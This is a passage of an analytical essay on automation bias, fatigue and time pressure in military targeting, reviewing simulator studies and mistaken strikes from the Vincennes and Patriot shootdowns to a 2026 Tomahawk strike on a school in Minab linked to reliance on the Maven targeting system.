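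Agreement with the software can fall because people reject more bad advice or because they reject more good advice. Since each strike decision had two options, a simple sum helps to separate these:

times she agreed + times she was correct = 2 × correct advice accepted + wrong advice given

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and 60 are right. At first an operator accepts 50 of the right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so she agrees with the program 70 times and makes the correct decision 70 times. Later she accepts only 40 of the right ones and the same 20 wrong ones, and both figures fall to 60. If the program is equally reliable throughout, a fall in both agreement and accuracy means she is rejecting more correct advice. If agreement falls more than accuracy, she is also accepting less wrong advice.

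The sum applies only roughly here, because the software's reliability varied slightly during the session and the two declines didn't coincide closely. But it fits Wohleber's suggestion that judging the software's advice is a separate task that tired people may drop. The students relied on the software too much at the start and too little by the end. Their late errors therefore look more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, and a warning to trust the software less could have made those errors worse.

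Giving people more to do may keep them alert. Wohleber cites an earlier simulation in which performance stopped declining once participants could destroy the threats they detected. An armed force could hardly let crews destroy targets to keep them alert, but short periods of other work might have a similar effect.

### Too much to do

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, competing tasks draw attention away from checking, so overload might be expected to increase automation bias. Lin, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2019), in which 101 students supervised several simulated drones under lighter or heavier demands. Students under heavier demands performed worse and felt more distressed. They also tended to rely less on the software's advice, even though it was fairly reliable and accepting it would have saved effort. Conscientious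 people were especially likely to override the software, apparently because they wanted to take charge.

The amount of automation had a separate effect. Students relied more on software that did more of the job, although it didn't reduce their workload. A command that automates more to relieve overloaded officers could therefore leave them just as busy and more dependent on the software.

Overload can still be harmful despite these results. Overloaded students did worse, and in an earlier study on the same simulator, overloaded participants left more surveillance images unprocessed. The effect of such neglect on civilians depends on how the system treats an unanswered request. In Wohleber's simulator, an unanswered request expired without a strike. If a headquarters treats silence as consent, or expects an officer to clear every name before her shift ends, the same neglect could let a wrong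 nomination through.

### From tired crews to civilian deaths

None of these studies counted unlawful strikes. The surveys show that many American drone crews were short of sleep and that the Air Force had too few crews. The experiments suggest that such crews would misidentify more targets and miss more changes in a scene, but they don't show how many more civilians would die. The simulator participants were students whose targets were tanks, and some of their mistakes would have spared people.

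Finding that a crew was tired during a bad strike doesn't show that fatigue helped cause it. US investigators listed fatigue among the factors in a crewed gunship's 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Suppose an inquiry into 100 unlawful strikes found that the crews were sleepy in 50. If half of all crews were sleepy, as in one Predator squadron in 2006, sleepy crews would be no more common in unlawful strikes than in others. But if only a quarter of the crews in comparable lawful strikes were sleepy, fatigue would look like a risk.

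The Air Force already collects data of this kind about accidents. *Fatigue-Related Aviation Mishaps* (2020) analyses 19,920 mishap reports from an Air Force safety database that records whether fatigue played a part. Researchers would need a similar record of strikes, including uneventful strikes. It would have to show how long each person had slept, preferably measured by a wrist monitor because crews often misreport their rest. It would also have to include the hour of the shift, the other tasks under way, what the software recommended and which sources the reviewer opened. Someone outside the unit would then have to establish who was killed.

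Researchers could compare crew fatigue in each strike that killed civilians by mistake with fatigue in several other strikes of similar urgency, in similar places. Without that matching, they might blame fatigue for errors made on hard nights, when crews are tired but targets are also harder to identify. A force could get a clearer answer sooner by randomly assigning serving crews to a rested or a tired shift in a simulator and comparing how many known errors each group caught in the same target nominations.

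Even good data on civilian deaths would not settle who is legally responsible. As with the officer who had thirty seconds for each check, the people who set an exhausted operator's schedule may be more to blame than she is. Air Force researchers had warned about fatigue by 2008, and GAO reported sleep problems among drone pilots in 2014 and 2020. After those warnings, a commander could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen mistakes by tired crews.

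## What investigators found in earlier mistaken strikes

No armed force has published strike records that show how often tiredness, haste or a wrong recommendation leads to civilian deaths. The nearest substitute is the official inquiry into a single mistaken strike, where investigators can read the chat logs, watch the footage and question the crew. Outsiders can rarely do this. Two of the best-documented cases involve air-defence systems much older than today's AI. According to the published findings on the drone strikes that follow them, the mistakes came from people interpreting video, and no algorithm recommended the target.

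### Patriot crews and a missile that was not there

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a US Army Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

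The rule of distinction protects civilians, so a mistaken attack on an allied warplane does not breach it. But the same mistake could have destroyed an airliner. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) asks whether, in that case, a crew that trusted the machine too much would have the guilty mind a war crime requires.

Many writers cite the Tornado shootdown as a classic example of automation bias, and the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found some evidence for this. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified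 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board also found causes unrelated to the battery crew's attitude to the machine. Because the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, they were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's automatic "friend or foe" query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and had limited information about the traffic around them.

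A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but it is hard to say what else they could have checked in that minute, since they had already queried the aircraft and received no answer. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, doubts that even experienced operators would have done much better with so little time and information. He also points out that operational testing had revealed that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

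The case is an imperfect example of automation bias. The crew relied on the classification more than its accuracy warranted, but the people who knew about its weakness had not warned them. Training could have reduced the crew's trust to a sensible level only if it had included the test results.

The battlefield also made false alarms more likely. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites a review of the war's first 30 days by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In that time, Iraq carried out nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If software had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside those nine attacks. Like the software searching for fighters in a mostly civilian city, Patriot crews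 had to pick out a few real targets among far more non-targets.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced measures that were supposed to put humans firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. About ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. A person now had more control over the decision to fire, but still had to rely on false radar data.

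*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that the Patriot crews had automation bias and that they learned it from the Army. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in the system. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

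### What the Vincennes crew did with correct data

The US Navy's training and staffing for Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides a ship's missiles, favoured human decisions, with several qualified sailors working to identify a single radar track. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

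The airliner was climbing, and Aegis recorded its altitude correctly. But when the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Three other sailors agreed that the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the case in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and noted that the three may not have reached that conclusion independently. Their agreement may therefore have added little to the first sailor's reports.

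Investigators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* said Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time he was also directing the gunfight, his ship had a jammed gun, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was in the area. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack that weekend. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

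In their paper on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Crowe contradicts them, writing that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The system supplied altitude, speed and position, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, so they could hardly have rejected an identification from Aegis.

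It seems more likely that they misread the data, and the display made that easy to do. Aegis did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system. Jaffe had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would calculate this automatically. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look at adding one.

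Ding describes two other ways the error could have happened. A sailor may have mistaken the plane's decreasing distance from the ship for decreasing altitude. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Someone who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the American aircraft instead.

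The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 had a similar origin. A sailor had picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft still at the airfield. Crowe thought the misidentification made little difference, because the crew had already labelled the plane "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have treated it the same way.

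The Vincennes shootdown is therefore better evidence of confirmation bias and a poor display than of distrust in machines. A general instruction to trust Aegis more would not have helped the sailors identify which of its numbers they had misread. They needed a display that showed at a glance that the plane was climbing, and someone to check the report that it was not.

### A convoy in Uruzgan

Crews with hours to watch a target can also misread it. On 21 February 2010, an American Predator followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for nearly four hours. US special forces were operating with Afghan troops several kilometres away, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The Predator's crew in Nevada came to believe that the vehicles were carrying these fighters. Two American helicopters then fired on the convoy and killed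 as many as 23 civilians.

The crew saw plenty of evidence against this belief, but reinterpreted or doubted it. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. When the vehicles turned away from the soldiers, the Americans took this as an attempt to outflank them. Video analysts in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew doubted the report and complained that the analysts were quicker to call out a child than a rifle. By the time the report reached the ground force commander, who had to decide whether to attack, it described adolescents instead of children.

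Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He also criticised two command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. He said headquarters staff had done too little to test the crew's account, although they had hours to do so. The commander still feared for his troops, but that fear came from the intercepts and the situation on the ground.

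Radio intercepts and the crew's own expectations led them to dismiss prayer, a change of direction and reports of children, without any software label to influence them.

### A pickup truck in Somalia

On 1 April 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup truck near El Buur in Somalia. Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, had accepted a lift from the men in it. The mother and daughter survived the first missile and ran. The task force watching the video believed one surviving man was escaping and launched another missile, which killed Luul and Mariam.

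The Intercept's *Civilian Harm* (2023) published the military's investigation. The analysts had recorded when each "ADM", or adult male, got in or out of the truck. They had counted Luul as one of the men and had not noticed Mariam. They also disagreed about whether the truck held four people or five, a sign that they did not understand what they were seeing. After the strike, their most experienced analyst reviewed the footage repeatedly and counted six. Somali officials told The Intercept that there had been seven.

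The task force had spent months preparing to attack its targets but rushed the strike. Its investigator concluded that "time was the biggest factor" in the mistake about Luul and found that the team was under "perceived pressure" to strike as quickly as possible, though the released pages do not give the source of that pressure. The pages also show that the team was short of experience. Its most senior member on duty had analysed drone video for eight years, but the youngest had done so for only six months, and the unit had lost many of its experienced staff because of a contracting problem.

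People outside the investigation described pressure from higher up. A US intelligence source told The Intercept that commanders in the force responsible for drone attacks in Somalia, Libya and Yemen competed for high body counts in 2017 and 2018. A former drone pilot and strike analyst said new awards for drone operators made some people want to carry out more strikes. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia, and commanders closer to the operation could approve them. Neither source showed that these incentives caused this strike, but such pressure may be why analysts who disagreed about the number of passengers did not stop to resolve the disagreement.

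The rules still required "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Sarah Harrison, then a Pentagon lawyer, wondered why the force had not reassessed the risk to civilians before firing at the survivor, Luul. She was in the open by then, wearing a long, loose garment and holding a child. The investigator recommended that senior analysts tell their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed. The Intercept found no sign that anyone had acted on this recommendation.

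### A white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a Reaper crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US intelligence expected another attack and had warned that the attackers might use a similar car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts saw him and his colleagues load containers of water into the car and concluded that the containers held explosives. A missile hit the car after he drove it into his family's courtyard, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

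Officials at first repeated the crew's interpretation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous", and officials said a second explosion indicated that the car had contained a bomb. The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake about three weeks later, following a *New York Times* investigation that identified Ahmadi and traced his movements on the day of the strike.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and attributed it to errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but said a viewer would have to be looking for the child to notice. His recommendations included giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the others' interpretation.

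The pressure that day came mainly from the fear of letting a second bomber through and from an evacuation due to end two days later, not from a target for the number of strikes. That is closer to time pressure from an enemy than to a tempo a force chooses for itself. Still, the team had time during the eight hours of surveillance to find out where Ahmadi worked. Each new stop he made seemed to add to the case against him because the team already thought they knew who he was.

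### An aid convoy in Gaza

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen within about four minutes. All seven aid workers in the cars died. They had just escorted a convoy of aid lorries to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah. Earlier that evening, drone operators had seen armed men with the lorries, and Israeli officers came to believe that Hamas gunmen were in the charity's cars.

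The charity had given the army its plans in advance, but the details had not reached the officers who ran the strike. The drone's camera could not make out the logos on the cars' roofs in the dark. Israeli investigators concluded that an operator had mistaken a bag over someone's shoulder for a rifle. They called the attack a grave mistake caused by misidentification and errors in decision-making, and found that it broke the army's own procedures. In their public account, they put most of the blame on brigade-level officers and did not describe any demand from superiors to strike quickly.

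Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the victims was Australian. He broadly accepted the Israeli explanation and found no sign that the army had knowingly attacked the charity. He learned that local armed guards had travelled with the lorries, which helps to explain why the operators first suspected Hamas. He thought confirmation bias had probably made the misidentification worse.

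The army already had the convoy plan, the most useful contrary evidence, before the drone operators thought they saw someone with a gun. Better video analysis might have distinguished the bag from a rifle, but the operators would still have needed someone to tell them that the cars were supposed to be there.

### How much the shortage of time explains

The total time spent on a strike is a poor measure of how much checking went on. The Patriot and Vincennes crews had so little time that a careful check was barely possible. The Uruzgan and Kabul crews watched their targets for hours and still misidentified them. The Somali case shows that a force may also spend months on preparation and then hurry through identifying who is in the truck.

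Khan (2021), a reporter for the *New York Times*, studied American air strikes against Islamic State (ISIS). Among the sites she and her colleagues visited, forces had misidentified civilians as often in strikes planned far in advance as in sudden ones. In January 2017, a preplanned strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three ISIS buildings down the street untouched.

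Extra time helps only if people use it to test what they believe. In a Syrian village in November 2016, operators looking for an explosives factory saw white bags and thought they held ammonium nitrate, which is used in bombs. They attacked a truck that had left the compound and saw further explosions. The bags and explosions helped win approval for strikes on three buildings. Each step gave the operators another reason to continue, although none involved an independent source. The military's later review contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence.

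The evidence for haste and exhaustion is better for Kunduz. The US Central Command inquiry into the gunship's attack on the hospital there in 2015 named fatigue and a high operational tempo as contributing causes. The special forces who requested the strike had been fighting for nearly five days. The gunship's crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing, and so lacked information they would normally have had.

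### Lewis's baseline and his case for AI

To judge whether targeting software makes misidentification worse, researchers need to know how common it was before. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who has studied civilian casualties in American operations for many years, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he and a colleague cited research that ranked misidentification as one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations generally.

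Misidentification appears much less often in the Pentagon's own records from Iraq and Syria than in reporters' findings on the ground. Khan and her colleagues obtained 1,311 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, of which the military had judged 216 credible. In those records, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of cases, which would be about nine of the 216. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

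Lewis had predicted that the military would undercount its misidentifications because it had few troops on the ground to find out who the victims were. The reporters could visit only some sites and did not choose them at random, so their figures have limits too. But the gap between their figures and the official 4 per cent is large enough to make the official figure a bad baseline for comparing strikes with and without AI. A force that began to investigate properly after adopting AI might seem to make more mistakes because it was finding more of them.

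Failure to detect civilians was a larger problem than misidentification at the sites Khan visited. It played a part in 37 per cent of the credible cases there, and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. These shares overlap with those for misidentification because one strike can involve both errors. At Tokhar in Syria in July 2016, an American task force bombed houses where it saw only ISIS fighters, but villagers had been sheltering in them every night for a month. The military estimated that seven to 24 civilians might have died, whereas Khan documented more than 120 deaths.

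Lewis thinks AI could prevent some of these errors. With a colleague at CNA, an American research organisation, he has proposed software that would warn a crew when civilians enter the area or when the scene no longer matches the estimate of civilian harm. It could also warn them that they may have confused one vehicle with another, or that a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. The software would be used to identify reasons to stop a strike, whereas targeting systems are usually used to nominate people as targets.

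The proposal fits several of the cases well. In Kabul, a detector might have flagged the child in the courtyard two minutes before launch. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. Analysts who later watched the grainy video on a 62-inch screen realised that the object was a small person, probably a child. A program that examined every frame could perhaps have flagged the object as a possible person before the attack, and its false alarms would have led to delays or missed targets rather than civilian deaths.

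A video detector would have done less at Tokhar, where the villagers were indoors. It might also have done little in Uruzgan, where analysts warned the crew about children and the crew argued with them. The crew might have found a computer's warning harder to dispute, or easier to dismiss if the detector often gave false alarms. Crews who relied on such warnings might also make omission errors, missing civilians the detector failed to flag.

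Lewis himself told Khan that the United States had used its precise weapons to carry out attacks that it might not have attempted before, such as strikes in city streets, rather than "to buy down risk for civilians". Software that reduces misidentification could likewise lead a force to carry out more strikes. If a force misidentifies its target in ten of 100 strikes, software that halves the error rate makes civilians safer only if the force then carries out fewer than 200 strikes. At 300 strikes, it would misidentify 15 targets.

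He therefore seems right about what AI could do, particularly where civilians are visible but nobody notices them. Whether it would save lives depends on commanders being willing to cancel strikes because of its warnings, and not treating fewer mistakes per strike as a reason to strike more often.

### Armed forces as their own investigators

In almost all of these cases, the force that carried out the strike also decided whether it had done anything wrong.

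| Strike | Who investigated | Official conclusion | Discipline announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air airliner, 1988 | A US Navy team, with review by Pentagon leaders | No culpable conduct aboard the ship | None |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A Royal Air Force board, in parallel with the US Army | The Patriot crew complied with the rules of engagement | None in the British summary |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | A US Army general | Failures of reporting and command | Reprimands for four officers, lesser measures for two |
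| Somalia, 2018 | An officer from the same task force | The strike complied with the rules of engagement | None |
| Kabul, 2021 | The US Air Force's inspector general | No violation of law, including the law of war | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | An Israeli military fact-finding body | A serious failure that broke army procedures | Dismissal of two officers, reprimands for three |

Most of these conclusions do not answer the legal question. A crew can follow the rules of engagement and still fail to take a feasible precaution, and breaking an army's own procedures, as happened in Gaza, does not automatically breach IHL. The Israeli investigators passed their findings to the army's chief lawyer, who had not announced a decision on criminal charges when Binskin reported four months after the strike. Only the Kabul conclusion expressly addresses the law of war, and the investigator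 said the people involved had made an honest mistake. Whether an honest mistake is enough to avoid a breach depends on the disputed test of what a commander should have known.

None of the 1,311 American assessments that Khan and her colleagues read included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and only one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. A spokesman for US Central Command told Khan that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, was not in itself a reason for discipline. That may be correct as law, but investigators seldom did enough to find out whether the information really was the best available. They visited the strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

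Military reviews of reported civilian deaths relied heavily on video from the same kinds of aircraft that had failed to show the civilians before the strike. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, the military dismissed reports of civilian deaths partly because its footage, which lasted one minute and 22 seconds, showed none. Sixteen civilians had died. The Pentagon did not acknowledge their deaths until September 2020, after years of questions from the *New York Times*. The lack of an official finding of a violation is therefore weak evidence that a strike was lawful.

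When a military investigates itself, that also affects which causes appear in the record. Ding observes that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who may not want to implicate the senior officials who buy equipment. The 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. An inquiry that begins with the last few minutes before a launch tends to find errors by the people in the room. Confirmation bias is also a convenient diagnosis, because it allows a force to admit that its people were wrong without admitting that they were careless, or that someone had given them too little time and too few colleagues.

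Some findings deserve more confidence because they embarrass the institution that published them. The investigating officer who cleared the strike in Somalia still recorded that the team was rushed and that some members had no experience with drone video, and he had little reason to invent either fact. A British board criticised an ally's training and software while praising the ally's cooperation. Binskin came from outside the Israeli army but depended on it for access to its evidence.

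None of these inquiries compared its case with similar strikes that went well. The American assessments could have provided part of that comparison, but their forms had no place to record the factors behind an error, and most of the spaces for lessons were empty or redacted. For the 2018 Joint Chiefs study, one researcher looked for patterns across the cases, but he told the *New York Times* that the final report left out almost all of his findings.

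## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Unlike a drone, a Tomahawk has no sensor operator watching the building before the strike. It flies to coordinates that planners have chosen, so staff have to catch any mistake about the target before launch. The case is included here because officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have reportedly named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes.

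*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Scahill, who interviewed survivors and rescuers for Drop Site News, recounts how a preschool teacher told her pupils to get under their desks when the first explosion shattered the windows. Another explosion followed soon after.

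### A file that stayed wrong for years

The school stood on land once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, UN investigators found that the school had operated since 2016 and that a wall separated it from the compound.

In September 2026, Bloomberg's reporters reconstructed the American side of the story from interviews with anonymous officials. Their article, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, describes commercial satellite images that anyone could have seen. They show that builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

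The US military's main intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting, still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. The remarks are not public, so the analyst may have recorded new walls without realising that they enclosed a school. Even so, the remarks gave the US military a reason to recheck the site, and for more than six years it did not put them where targeting staff would see them.

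Staff had at least one more chance to find the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the US normally handles a deliberate target of this kind. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, probably had the compound on its target list, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to look for changes between satellite images taken at different times.

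Under that procedure, reviewers order the comparison most likely to reveal a change only if they already suspect one. The people Albergotti interviewed did not know whether anyone ordered that comparison for Minab.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System to plan it. By 2026 Maven combined more than 150 kinds of data. According to Albergotti, it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. None of the accounts of the Minab strike attributes the error to a language model.

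Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets. Central Command considered the Revolutionary Guard's navy a high priority, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and assess how the targets fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

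The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That averages about 430 a day, less than half the first day's count.

Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such a large attack had left less time to finalise targets. That could explain why nobody caught the wrong entry in February, but not why it was there, since no one was hurrying to attack Minab in 2019.

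The time pressure also differed from that on the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them. The United States chose when to start its attack and how large to make it. It had a military reason to strike many targets at once, since Iran could disperse its forces after the first explosions. But that reason hardly applies to every building on the list. Leaving out a building whose file was years old would have barely weakened an attack on more than 1,000 targets.

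No civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. If a proper review took ten minutes, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about 17 hours each. Officials also told Bloomberg that planners had decided not to involve the team. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

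### The alert that never came

According to the officials, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Nobody has reported that Maven raised an alert about the school. If staff took the lack of an alert to mean the file was up to date, they made an omission error.

The false classification at Minab was years old and seems to have come from people. The mistake would have been a commission error if, for example, a program had instead labelled the school a barracks in a new image, and an analyst who would otherwise have recognised the school had accepted the label.

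Maven did present the site as a recommended target, which complicates this reading, and the recommendation was wrong. An officer who approved it only because it was on the list would have made a commission error. But the site was described as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which was a reasonable target given what the commanders wanted to achieve. An officer could have examined the ranking carefully and still approved the strike, because the mistake was in the description. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a check that people didn't do because they thought the software was doing it.

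Training staff to question Maven's recommendations might therefore have achieved little. They could have debated whether the navy should rank above an air base without looking at a current picture of Minab. They needed to know which checks Maven performed and which it left to them. Palantir says it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. In a typical omission error, an existing alarm fails to sound, but Central Command's staff may have been relying on a check that Maven did not perform.

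Whether their mistake was automation bias depends partly on why they expected an alert, which Bloomberg's reporters could not establish. If an instructor told them that Maven would catch old intelligence, they may have been reasonable to believe it, and the instructor or the command would bear much of the blame. If they assumed it because Maven was so good at other things, their behaviour would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of how people shift their attention away from work a machine seems to be handling. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

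Time pressure could also have produced the same behaviour. An officer with two minutes for a target might skip the imagery whatever she believed about the software. She would then have a motive to tell investigators that she had thought Maven would warn her, since that sounds better than admitting she hadn't looked. Training materials and messages from before the strike would be better evidence of what staff believed. Investigators could also check whether the screen showed when anyone had last reviewed the site, because ignoring a date from years earlier would be a different failure from never seeing one.

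### Officials, Palantir and Semafor's sources

Soon after the strike, critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. Albergotti rejected this in a March 2026 article for the news site Semafor. His sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists before a war. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that a closer look at satellite imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school just by scanning Iranian business listings.

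Six months later, officials who had worked on the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had helped create the conditions for the strike, along with poor information about the site, a compressed schedule and cuts in civilian protection staff.

The two accounts agree that people created the false entry and failed to correct it, but differ on whether reliance on AI contributed to that failure. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they had been directly involved in the investigation. Albergotti's sources mostly described how the military would normally have reviewed such a target, and they spoke in the month the full inquiry began.

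Nobody outside the government can yet check what Bloomberg's anonymous sources said, and the sources told the reporters that they could share only limited information. Over-reliance on AI might be a formal finding based on software logs, or just how a few officials summed up their interviews. The sources may also have had reasons to stress some causes over others, since blaming Maven takes some attention away from the analysts and blaming staff cuts directs it towards Hegseth. However, much of what they described embarrasses their own institution, including the 2019 note and the decision to leave out the civilian harm mitigation team.

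A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence that the company's software was at fault. This could be true even if the officials are right, because Maven may have worked as designed while Central Command's staff relied on it for something it did not do. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that distinction, though. It also employs several former senior military officials, some of whom work in Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If staff there widely misunderstood what Maven checked, it would be useful to know whether anyone from Palantir had noticed and corrected them.

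After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that AI could have helped at Minab, and suggests that the military could have had such a check before the war if someone had asked for it. Larry Lewis, who proposed software to warn crews about civilians, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian protection features in AI tools and so do not get them.

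The new check's value depends on which sources it can search. A program that searched only the main database would have missed the mistake, because the file there was internally consistent. To catch it, the program would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or public information about the school. The anonymous claim that the check has caught "some" anomalies does not include how many it missed. Staff who once expected Maven to flag stale intelligence now have more reason to expect this, which may make them less likely to verify the intelligence themselves.

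The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. A preliminary review had found by early March that the United States was probably responsible, yet on 14 July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials said the full investigation was nearly complete. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). O'Connor wrote on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

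Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the Pentagon's final report on the strike. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay handing it over for as long as it described the investigation as ongoing, as one of its officials did in October.

### The UN finding and the American reply

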